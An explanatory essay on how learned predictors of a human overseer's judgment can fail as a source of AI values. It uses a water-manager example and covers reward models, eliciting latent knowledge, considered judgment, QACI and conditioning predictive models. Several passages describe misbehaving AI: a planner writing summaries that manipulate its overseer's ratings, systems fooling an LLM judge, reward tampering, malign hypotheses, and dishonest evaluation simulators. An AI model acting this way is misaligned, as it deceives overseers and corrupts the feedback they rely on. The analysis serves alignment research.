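# How predictions of human judgment can fail as a source of values for AI

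## Using a predicted human as a source of values

A preference oracle is a learned model that predicts what a particular person, the overseer, would approve, prefer or conclude. An AI system treats these predictions as the values to act on. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, rely on such a model. Nobody can write human values down as a formula, but people can give examples of their judgment, and machine learning is good at generalizing from examples. However, a model can match thousands of the overseer's past ratings and still mispredict the next one, and a system that acts on that prediction may do something the overseer would have refused.

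### Why not ask the overseer every time

Asking a person makes sense for rare, important decisions, but it becomes unreliable when decisions are frequent and fast. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run in a mode where the user must approve commands one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

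These are a company's own figures, published to support its product decision, and the testers worked in a dummy environment where they had nothing to lose. People guarding their own files may pay more attention. But the decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, and it matches common experience with cookie banners. Users do exercise judgment when the question seems worth it, rejecting 39% of the longer plans that Claude Code submits for approval.

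Anthropic's check looks for harmful actions and doesn't try to guess what the user would click, so it is not a preference oracle. But the figures show why designers want a substitute for human reviewers, who are slow, expensive and unable to stay attentive indefinitely. A predictor is a learned model that outputs what the overseer would say, rate or choose, and it can do this a million times a day without fatigue.

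### The running example

Suppose Hugh manages a small town's water supply. A planner, which is an AI system that proposes courses of action, suggests how to run it: which basin to drain for repairs, or when to buy water from the next district. Write H(x) for the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give plan x, and Ĥ(x), read "H-hat", for the rating that the predictor outputs. The planner draws up candidates and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating:

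x* = argmax Ĥ(x)

Hugh himself does not appear in this formula. His judgment affects the choice only through whatever training made Ĥ resemble H.

The notation also makes H look more definite than it is. The rating Hugh enters on a busy morning may differ from his considered judgment, which is the answer he would give with enough time, information and help. Either could be the target, meaning what the predictor is meant to predict. For now, let H(x) be the rating Hugh would give after reading an honest description of the plan, with nobody trying to sway him.

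### Approval-directed agents

The name Hugh comes from *Approval directed agents*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The essay describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length" and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to produce the best outcome. In chess, a goal-directed program plays moves that win, while an approval-directed program plays moves that Hugh would think are good. The approval-directed program would not play a winning sacrifice if Hugh would consider it a blunder however long he studied it.

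Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two, Arthur or Hugh, therefore limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Hugh would still want such an assistant because the rating is hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once while spending his actual time on something else. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision worth a few pence, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge very small steps, such as which branch of the game tree a chess program should explore next. Christiano argues that if Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about every one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

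However, the real Hugh never spent those hours, so there is no record of what he would have concluded, and the predictor has to extrapolate from the hurried ratings he did give.

Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he correctly believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses despite the risk. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing a doomed one, and 0.995 for the detour in either case, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh's values are the same in both versions, but he converts them into numbers differently, and a predictor that learned the order of his ratings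 but not their spacing would miss the difference.

Christiano also argued that the failures of approval-direction are mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, he gets a half-hearted assistant, whereas a slightly wrong goal can produce a system that works against its users and hides this from them. Another of his essays, Arbital's *Act based agents*, argues that many roughly right models of Hugh lead to acceptable behaviour, because even a crude one predicts that he would object to being killed or manipulated and would like to be consulted. A related essay, Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, argues that scarce approval data need not be a problem, because a good predictor can learn most of what Hugh values by watching people go about their lives. It needs only enough ratings to confirm that he approves of actions that lead to outcomes he wants.

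The crater argument is persuasive about errors that leave a model roughly right everywhere, but less so about a model that is right nearly everywhere and badly wrong about the few plans the planner ends up choosing. Christiano listed some such exceptions himself, including a person other than Hugh entering the approval data and a simple program that mimics Hugh's judgments to influence Arthur. He thought most of the exceptions were obscure, and he thought they were most likely when the agent learns approval from labelled examples. He would not have wanted to use that version when the stakes were high, but engineers now train most models of human approval this way.

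### Reward modelling

The engineering form of the idea is reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a research direction for alignment. A reward model learns from a user's feedback how to score a system's behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent by strengthening whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. The user does not have to rate every step, which matters because an agent may need the equivalent of weeks of play to learn a single Atari game.

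The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. Hugh may recognise a good pumping schedule without being able to design one, so the trained agent can outdo him at the task even though his judgment sets the standard. The proposal also assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and this second assumption fails whenever a preference oracle goes wrong.

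For language models the feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard method, as set out by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

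If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to minimise −log P for the answers people chose, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. If Hugh only compares plans in pairs, the model can learn that he prefers draining a basin in March to draining it in July without learning whether he would accept either. Its top-scoring plan is the best of those available, but Hugh might still find it unacceptable.

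Human comparisons cost money, and developers need them for the outputs of the model they are training, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes in its chapter on preference data. Because of the cost, many developers turned to language-model judges, which are existing language models given written instructions, a prompt and two candidate answers, and asked which answer is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges that write out a critique and a chain of reasoning before the verdict, and says they are more accurate than models that output only a score. Developers use both language-model judges and ordinary reward models, though Lambert's book reports that the judges tend to do worse on tests designed for reward models.

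Training AI on predicted human judgment is ordinary practice in 2026. When a program can check an answer, as with much mathematics and code, developers can train the model on the results. For other tasks, training against a reward model or a language-model judge "remains the predominant training paradigm", according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The developers of the Chinese model family DeepSeek-V4 trained specialist models by reinforcement learning with reward models, then used more than ten specialists as teachers for one final model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). An error in a specialist's reward model could therefore reach a model that never trained against that reward model.

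Liu and colleagues also use the term "preference oracle", for the large model whose verdicts their experiment defines as correct. Some of the systems they trained learned to fool it. In Hugh's town, Ĥ's verdicts are not correct by definition, and Ĥ is wrong if it disagrees with Hugh.

### Priors, training data and search

Four ideas from statistics and machine learning recur in all the failures.

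A predictor has to choose among explanations of the ratings it has seen. Suppose one hypothesis is that Hugh likes cheap repairs, and a second is that he likes them except when water is short. The prior is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, say 60% for the first and 40% for the second. The posterior is the weight after seeing the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one.

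Suppose all of Hugh's ratings date from wet winters. Both hypotheses predicted them equally well, so the posterior is still 60 to 40, however many ratings there are. Now the planner proposes a cheap repair in a drought. The first hypothesis predicts a rating of 0.9 and the second 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.62. The weights in that average come entirely from the prior. A single summer rating would help a great deal. If the first hypothesis assigned Hugh's summer rating a probability of 0.1 and the second assigned it 0.8, the weights would move to about 16% and 84%, and the predicted rating for the repair would fall to 0.31.

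A neural network has a prior in a loose sense, because its design and training favour some ways of extending the data over others, even though it keeps no explicit list of weighted hypotheses. Theorists often work with the universal prior, which covers all computer programs and favours short ones.

The training distribution is the range and mix of cases that the training examples came from, which here is wet winters. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the predictor later faces. Leike and colleagues observe that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only within the training distribution, but that a reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that the agent avoids the bad ones.

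Optimisation pressure is how hard the planner searches for plans with high predicted ratings. If Ĥ wildly overrates one plan in every hundred thousand, a planner that considers ten plans has about one chance in ten thousand of finding such a plan, while one that considers ten million will find about a hundred and rank them at the top of its list. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, and its average accuracy is little guide to how accurately it rates the winning plan. Training an agent against a reward model applies the same pressure through many small updates.

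### Four routes to one wrong rating

Suppose plan d is to drain the north basin in August, when the contractor is cheap. The hospital relies on that basin in an emergency, and its own tanks last a day. Hugh would rate the plan 0.2 if it were described to him honestly. But the predictor outputs 0.9, so the planner starts draining the basin. This could have happened in four ways.

The predictor's output may match the judgment of someone or something other than Hugh. Suppose Hugh's deputy, who cares mostly about the budget, filled in the rating forms under Hugh's login whenever Hugh was away. The predictor has learned to give the deputy's ratings for money-saving plans, and 0.9 is an excellent prediction of the deputy's rating.

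The system being judged may influence the judgment. Here Hugh entered every rating himself, but he read summaries that the planner wrote, and the planner's training had favoured summaries that earned high ratings. Over time the summaries listed fewer affected users. Hugh approved several drainage plans without learning who depended on the basins, and those approvals became training data. The predictor accurately predicts what he would enter after reading another such summary.

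The predictor may face a question unlike those in its training data. Hugh gave the ratings himself and the summaries were honest, but they all date from wet winters, when he welcomed any cheap repair. The predictor therefore predicts that he will welcome any cheap repair in August too. Nobody deceived anyone, but the model generalized wrongly to a season missing from its data.

Finally, the prior may give weight to a hypothesis that contains an agent with its own goals. One program that reproduces all of Hugh's winter ratings contains an agent that wants the basin empty for its own reasons. The program predicts accurately as long as this increases its weight, then outputs a false 0.9 for the plan that matters to the agent. This problem is the strangest of the four, and the case for taking it seriously rests on theoretical arguments about ideal predictors.

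Feedback is corrupted when the process being judged has altered it, as the planner's summaries altered Hugh's ratings. A training process that rewards high ratings is enough to cause this, even if the planner intends nothing. A hypothesis is malign when an agent has shaped its predictions to serve the agent's own goals. The same missing summer data can allow both ordinary extrapolation errors under distribution shift and errors from a malign hypothesis. Ordinary errors occur wherever the model happens to generalise badly, while malign errors occur where they are useful to the agent. An error rate measured on a random sample of plans would therefore be a poor guide to malign errors.

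The remedy also depends on the cause. More summer ratings would fix the distribution shift, but they wouldn't remove the influence on Hugh if he kept reading the planner's summaries, because every new rating would carry the same distortion. Checking who filled in the forms would expose the deputy but wouldn't address the other three causes. Leike and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reward gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward model, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that produces the reward. They note that a more accurate model helps against gaming, while tampering may call for protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback.

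### When the prediction is right and Hugh is wrong

In a fifth case the predictor makes no mistake, so a better one would not change the outcome. Hugh reads an accurate summary that mentions the hospital, but he believes the hospital's tanks last a week. He would rate the plan 0.9, the predictor outputs 0.9, and the town drains the basin.

This could be common. In Anthropic's test, more than 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, so a model that predicted every click perfectly would have approved it just as often. A person also doesn't always have one stable preference to predict. *Lecture 8* of the course on Lambert's book notes that human preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive for complex choices. If Hugh prefers plan a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of single scores for the plans can match all three of his answers.

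An agent optimising for predicted approval can exploit Hugh's mistakes as well as the predictor's. Christiano noted in the Arbital essay that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. He suggested applying approval-direction inside the agent too, so that Arthur would take each step of his own reasoning only if Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for his own blind spots, so Arthur would not run one. But Hugh would then have to judge steps of reasoning, and he can misjudge those as easily as he misjudged the tanks.

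Whether a mistake counts as Hugh's or the predictor's also depends on what the predictor is meant to predict. If the target is what Hugh would enter on the form, 0.9 is correct. If the target is his considered judgment, 0.9 is an error, because Hugh would have answered 0.2 if he had taken the time to ring the hospital.

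## Which judgment the predictor is predicting

The predictor could also target the judgment Hugh would reach if he had centuries to think, which might differ from both the 0.9 he would enter on the form for the August drainage and the 0.2 of his considered judgment. Suppose the 0.2 rests on a rule he has followed all his working life, never to run down the hospital's supply to save money. After centuries of thought, he might decide that the rule neglects the poorer households whose bills the saving would cut and settle on 0.6, or he might end up below 0.2, at 0.05.

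A planner that carries out anything rated above 0.5 would drain the basin if it used the recorded rating of 0.9 or the rating of 0.6 after centuries of reflection, but not if it used the considered judgment of 0.2. One phone call could resolve the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, but not the difference between 0.2 and 0.6, which is a disagreement about what matters. Hugh's office has thousands of forms on file, but it has his considered judgment only for the few plans he checked, and it has no record of a judgment made after centuries of reflection, since nobody has reflected for that long.

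### The recorded rating

Training on Hugh's forms rewards a predictor for reproducing whatever process produced the numbers, including its mistakes. The most exact account of this comes from work on a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. They asked how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the problem mathematically and proved two results about what feedback can achieve.

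One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The system may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but the developers have only the same reports, so they cannot reward it for being right about the sun. Sunshine is latent for them, meaning that it affects what they see but they do not observe it directly.

In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy (a way of answering) to every distribution of cases it might face. The agent is robustly capable if each of those policies has the highest possible expected reward. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", but the developers check answers against a different station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops copying the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. No real system is optimal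 under every change of circumstances, so the definition describes a limit that better systems might approach. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable.

The developers' feedback comes from an evaluator, which may be a person or a procedure. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluation simulator is a system that answers with the evaluator's best guess, whether or not that guess is correct.

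Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

Suppose Hugh can rate a repair only "approve" or "refuse". For cheap repairs that affect the hospital, there is a 30% chance that he would approve after checking, but an 80% chance that he will tick "approve" on the form. The best guess about his considered judgment is then refusal, but the best guess about the form is approval, and training rewards matching the form. Random slips are less harmful. If Hugh unpredictably ticked the wrong box one time in ten, the chance of "approve" on the form would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and refusal would still be the best guess. More ratings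 can therefore average out Hugh's random slips, but they only make the predictor learn his habitual errors more precisely. Errors caused by fatigue can be predictable too. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and a model given the length of the session could learn that pattern.

The theorem covers almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy depends on the circumstances and that the agent's answer does not change anything else that the reward depends on. The second condition excludes a planner whose summaries change Hugh's mind. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions in the same way.

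Most of these conditions are used to show that the agent is dishonest, meaning that it has an accurate model of the world and so believes something other than what it answers. The definition of the reward is enough to show that an agent with maximal reward will match the evaluator. For a preference oracle, that result is bad enough, because the town loses its water whether or not the predictor internally represents what Hugh would have said after ringing the hospital.

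Better feedback does not guarantee that a predictor will learn to predict Hugh's considered judgment. Theorem 5.2 shows that this is true even if Hugh spends a year checking every plan thoroughly, so that every recorded rating equals his considered judgment. In the paper's example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model that learned to report correctness and a model that learned to report the engineer's opinion would both score perfectly. They would disagree only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Similarly, a predictor of Hugh's considered judgment and a predictor of his ratings would differ on the first plan whose dangers he cannot uncover in the time he has.

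This result does not need the technical conditions of Theorem 5.1. It requires that the evaluator be wrong somewhere outside the training distributions, and that the training method be indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the developers know. Such a method may produce the evaluation simulator. This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the theorem gives no probability, and a method that happened to favour honest reporting would not be indifferent. The theorem also does not cover training that uses information about a model's internal workings, which the paper suggests as a direction for future experiments. As with Hugh's wet winters, the underlying difficulty is that two hypotheses fit all the data equally well, and the theorem adds that perfect labels do not remove this difficulty.

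Applying these results to preference oracles changes what counts as failure. In eliciting latent knowledge, developers want the system's own knowledge, so a system that gives them the human's opinion has failed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) calls this failure the human simulator. A preference oracle is supposed to simulate the human, and it fails when it simulates the rating process instead, in which Hugh fills in a short form on a busy morning with a wrong belief about the tanks. Hugh's considered judgment now corresponds to the sunshine, since nobody observes it directly, and the process that generates the forms corresponds to the evaluator.

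The analogy is imperfect because Hugh's considered judgment, unlike whether the sun shone, depends on how long he has to think and whom he can ask. Someone has to specify those conditions before anyone can report his judgment honestly.

### Why nobody can simply subtract the errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that no amount of Hugh's behaviour can determine which of the recorded ratings were mistakes. We therefore cannot correct those mistakes from his behaviour alone.

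Their setting makes the learner's task easier by assuming it already knows Hugh's whole policy π, meaning what he would do in every situation. The learner has to split π into a reward function R, which represents what he wants, and a reasoning procedure p, which turns wants into actions and contains all his biases and mistakes. A split is acceptable if p(R) = π. But every R passes this test, because there is always a procedure that ignores R and outputs π.

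There are at least three accounts of why Hugh approved the drainage. The first is that he wants the hospital supplied and is wrong about the tanks. The second is that he reasons perfectly and wants to do exactly what he does in every situation. The third is that he wants the opposite of everything he does, and his reasoning is so perfectly backwards that he always chooses the worst action by his own values. The third account predicts every one of his actions, even though it sounds absurd.

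When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something, and argue that preferring simple accounts makes the problem worse. If (p, R) is the sensible account and −p is the procedure that treats any reward as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. An account on which Hugh has exactly the opposite values therefore fits his behaviour equally well, and it is only a few symbols longer. The account on which Hugh wants whatever he does is shorter than the sensible one, because it needs little beyond a description of his behaviour, while the sensible account must also specify which parts of that behaviour were mistakes.

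This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the sensible account short. The argument relies on a language in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. If the argument is right, a system that picked an acceptable R and maximised it could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

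Asking Hugh doesn't get round the result, because saying "I thought the tanks lasted a week" is part of his behaviour and so already part of π. The Hugh who reasons backwards would say it too. The learner needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, which no observation can supply. For example, nearly everyone would accept that when Hugh changes a rating after learning a fact, the new rating is closer to what he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people must share such assumptions.

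However, a predictor does not have to separate what Hugh wants from the errors he makes. The rival accounts all imply the same behaviour, including what he would say after ringing the hospital. A designer can therefore choose the circumstances in which his answer will count, without working out his true reward function. That choice is itself a normative assumption, but people can discuss it in ordinary language, and the predictor then only has to predict behaviour.

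### Considered judgment as a fixed point

"Enough time, information and help" does not specify how much is enough. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, another essay by Christiano, replaces the phrase with an equation.

Hugh receives a question Q as a file on his computer and has a few days to answer it. He can write programs, run experiments and consult friends. He also has a black box, J, which takes any question and replies at once. Write R^J for the function that gives Hugh's eventual answer to each question when he has J to consult. Then J reflects his considered judgment if

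J = R^J

J already gives the answer that Hugh would reach after days of work with J's help, so another round of the same reflection would not change it. Christiano includes J because the answer to a hard question depends on the answers to many others. Hugh cannot rate the drainage without knowing about the tanks, the forecast and the contractor, and he would like a well-considered answer about each first.

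In a simple case, one can solve the equation by substitution, even though it looks circular. J₀ contains Hugh's off-the-cuff answers. When the question is about the tanks, Hugh rings the hospital. When it is about the plan, he asks the box about the tanks and relies on the reply.

| Function | How long do the tanks last? | Rating of the drainage |
|---|---|---|
| J₀, off the cuff | a week | 0.9 |
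| J₁ = R^J₀ | a day | 0.9 |
| J₂ = R^J₁ | a day | 0.2 |
| J₃ = R^J₂ | a day | 0.2 |

In the second row, Hugh has rung the hospital to answer the question about tanks, but his rating of the plan still relies on the old answer. The rating is corrected one step later, and after that no answer changes. Substitution does not always settle like this, so Christiano appeals instead to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that at least one solution exists if J may answer at random, with set probabilities. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one solution or that every solution is good. A false answer could persist because Hugh keeps consulting it.

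Christiano's case for trusting considered judgment is that a person with J, Hugh, can break up problems far too hard for him to solve alone. To decide whether White can win from some chess position, Hugh asks J about each position that White could reach in one move. If those answers are right, so is his. He can recognise checkmate himself, so working backwards from the end of the game, the answers for earlier positions are correct too. To choose the best of a vast number of plans, he can split them in half, ask J for the best in each half, and compare the two. He can carry out a computation of any length by doing one step and asking J for the result of the rest. He can also ask J how to approach a question, or whether looking at a certain answer would lead him into a mistake.

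Against this, the Arbital essay considers a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would be no better than a first reaction because the child wouldn't know what to ask. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too, and perhaps a wiser being would say the same of an adult with a few days. Christiano thinks there is probably a threshold that adults have passed. He points to chess, where an adult with J would probably play perfectly and the child would still play terribly. But chess questions all end in positions that anyone can check, and the question of how to weigh a hospital's safety against poor households' bills does not, so the example is weak evidence about Hugh's values. Christiano also argues that even without a threshold, considered judgment is likely to be much wiser than the judgment people have now.

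If Hugh uses J to search through every possible argument for draining the basin, he may also find one that is extremely persuasive and false. Christiano answers that Hugh can check his reasoning in enormous detail using essentially no resources. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where it matters whether the error-correcting step removes more errors than it adds. He thinks careful checking would succeed, but says this is an intuition.

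The construction also cannot supply facts that nobody has. Hugh's considered judgment about the exact weight of Mars is useful only if he can find out the weight in a few days. Christiano replies that when a machine asks what to do and a fact is missing, the right answer may be to run an experiment. In the town, the experiment is phoning the hospital. A predictor that has never seen data on the hospital's tanks can work out that Hugh would ring, but not what he would hear, so the sensible output is "ring the hospital" rather than a rating.

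The real Hugh still provides some data about this target. In Christiano's design, the predictor answers 99% of the time. The other 1% triggers a session in which Hugh spends days on a question, consulting the predictor as he goes, and his answer is added to the training data. Choosing the questions for these sessions is a separate problem, because training on random ones would teach the predictor little about the ones that matter.

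### Reflection with no time limit

A few days would probably not be enough for Hugh to rethink his rule about the hospital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the more ambitious approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano gave a version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He defined the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection", and said the AI should take the action with the highest expected utility.

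Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "idealized". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify the process exactly enough for a machine to aim at it. He starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, which could be, for instance, the simplest program that accounts for a large amount of brain-scan data. He then mathematically defines an environment in which the modelled person can think for centuries with a computer of unlimited power. The AI would be asked to maximise whatever utility function this process outputs.

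Nobody has to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is one specific number even though it is hard to compute. An AI could act on guesses about the output, as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes without counting them. For example, it might guess that the person would not endorse poisoning a town, and avoid doing so from the start. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he claimed it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

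*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choices about how to model a person carry unstated ethical assumptions. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to underlie empathy, which is a reason to include it. Someone must also choose whose brain to model and how long to let it think. Each choice could change the conclusion reached after centuries of reflection, and an AI that maximises even slightly wrong values may produce a world very unlike the one that the right values would favour. A defender could reply that any wise enough person would eventually converge on the same values. The essay grants that this is possible but treats it as too uncertain to stake the future on.

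### Finding the right person

A definition that selects the simplest program fitting Hugh's data may pick out something other than Hugh. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warns that a deterministic universe might have a very short description. The best specification of Hugh's behaviour would then consist mainly of the universe's laws and starting state, which determine everyone's behaviour, including his. That program would reproduce the data without isolating Hugh, so it would have no obvious place to insert a new question. Similarly, if an agent with far greater resources is simulating Hugh, the program might pick out that agent, whose answers could depend on its own interests.

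Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a later proposal by Tamsin Leake, starts with the whole universe and tries to specify where in it the person, here Hugh, is. Leake and Persson wrote it out mathematically at the alignment organisation Orthogonal.

1. One Monday, a program generates a very long file of random bits, q, and shows it to Hugh. He spends the day with it and sends back a reply. The AI does nothing until the reply arrives.
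2. The file serves as an address. So much noise is very unlikely to turn up twice by chance, so "the place that contains q" picks out Hugh's computer on that Monday.
3. The formula considers all computable universes and all programs that could read a file out of a universe's state. One program, f, splits a state ω into the file and everything else: f(ω) = (q, τ). Another, g, reassembles them, so that g(q′, τ) is the same Monday with a different file, q′, on the screen.
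4. The new file contains a real question, such as how to score the AI's possible actions. The altered world runs forward until the hypothetical Hugh replies.
5. The formula reads the reply as mathematics and evaluates it to get a score for each action. Hugh may also reply with an expression that calls the whole procedure again, with his notes as the next question. A chain of such days can continue for millions of years, although no Hugh in it works for more than one.
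6. The AI takes the action that it expects to score best, after combining the scores from all the hypotheses about where q is and what Hugh would reply.

Hypotheses get more weight if f and g are short, fast programs and if the altered world shares more of its past with the real one. Leake and Persson also add protection against outsiders who might try to control the AI by making more copies of q elsewhere and arranging for a different reply. The formula favors the matching state closest in time to the expected one, and a valid reply must carry a signature computed from both the reply and the question. These measures make a wrong location less likely but do not rule it out. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Hugh's Monday would also contain q, and the argument about malign hypotheses is largely about who might have a reason to run such a simulation.

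The chain can also fail through ordinary accidents. If each day has a one-in-a-million chance that something like spilled coffee garbles the reply, a chain of a million days has about a 63% chance of at least one such failure. Running many copies of each day in parallel and taking a majority vote could correct these accidents, but it would not correct a bad idea that seemed convincing in most of the copies.

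### When the hypothetical person notices

The real Hugh receives noise, while the hypothetical Hugh opens a file that he expects to be noise and reads a question in plain English. The Arbital essay on considered judgment raises the same problem for its first design, which trains the predictor on random questions. In its example, a person flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a meaningful question about scientific method. The chance of any particular sequence is 2^−100,000, so the person would rightly conclude that something strange was going on. Christiano hoped that people would still behave sensibly, but thought their reaction hard to predict and essentially impossible to test.

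QACI avoids the surprise by choosing someone who knows the scheme. A briefed Hugh sees English on the screen, understands that he is in the counterfactual, and starts work. But briefing him cannot ensure that he still wants what the real Hugh wants. The real Hugh cares about the town he lives in, while the hypothetical Hugh has good evidence that he exists only as part of a calculation, and may come to care more about people in calculations, including himself, than about the hospital. If Hugh's values include concern for his own life and family, the two Hughs could disagree without either making a mistake. The person in the 2012 construction would have similar evidence, because real people don't have centuries to spare or an infinitely fast computer.

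For training data, QACI produces only one real example of Hugh's behaviour on such a day, and in that example he was looking at noise. The AI must therefore predict his answer to a real question entirely from its general knowledge of Hugh and of people like him.

A designer could avoid hypothetical people by defining the target as whatever the real Hugh and his neighbours conclude over the coming decades, while the AI keeps them safe. The AI would then not need to locate a hypothetical person, and there would be no artificial setting for anyone to notice. But the AI could influence their thinking throughout, and so influence the conclusions that define its target.

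## When the predictor answers as another agent

The predictor has to give Hugh's answer, whichever judgment a designer picks as the target. This is hard if the predictor is a language model, because Hugh wrote almost none of the text it learned from. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of documents by millions of different authors. Knowing the author helps, since an engineer, a novelist and a chatbot would each finish "the reservoir is" differently. A model that predicts well therefore uses clues about who is writing to continue in the same manner.

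To get Hugh's rating of the August drainage, a designer might give the model a form headed "Plan assessment, completed by Hugh, water manager", paste in the plan, and let the model fill in the number. The heading is only evidence about who wrote the page. A real water manager could have written it, but so could a satirical novelist or an AI system asked for a sample form. The model's prediction combines the ratings these authors would give, weighted by how likely each is to have written the page. Hugh would enter 0.2, but if the page reads like a sample of a successful application, 0.9 may be the better prediction.

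### Inferring the author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data: people write things, websites publish them, and developers collect and filter the pages. To predict the next part of a document, the model infers what circumstances probably produced the text so far, then predicts what text would follow from them. In the paper's example, if you learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you can infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday.

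A prompt can only specify what the camera shows. The designer can write on the page that Hugh completed the form, but that doesn't make it true, and a good predictor will assign some probability to another agent having completed it.

This account describes what a good predictor achieves but not how. When a reader of the forum version questioned the backward reasoning, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues replied that it was a way to think about prediction and that real models probably don't literally reason backward.

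The paper includes small demonstrations with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also identified the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. In another sample, it wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When it was instead asked for the author at the top of the page, it answered "Sophia". Hubinger and colleagues suggest that by the end of the article the model was treating its own prose as evidence that the author was an AI. But these are single samples, and OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

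### Why better answers point to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues use this account to argue that asking a predictor for very good answers can be dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

1. A capable predictor models the world that its training text came from, and that world contains AI systems that write.
2. As AI systems improve, an exceptionally good text is more and more likely to be the work of one.
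3. Some AI systems, now or later, may be malign, meaning that they have aims of their own and write to manipulate their readers.
4. A good enough prediction of a malign AI's text can do the same harm as the text itself.

The paper illustrates the second premise with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

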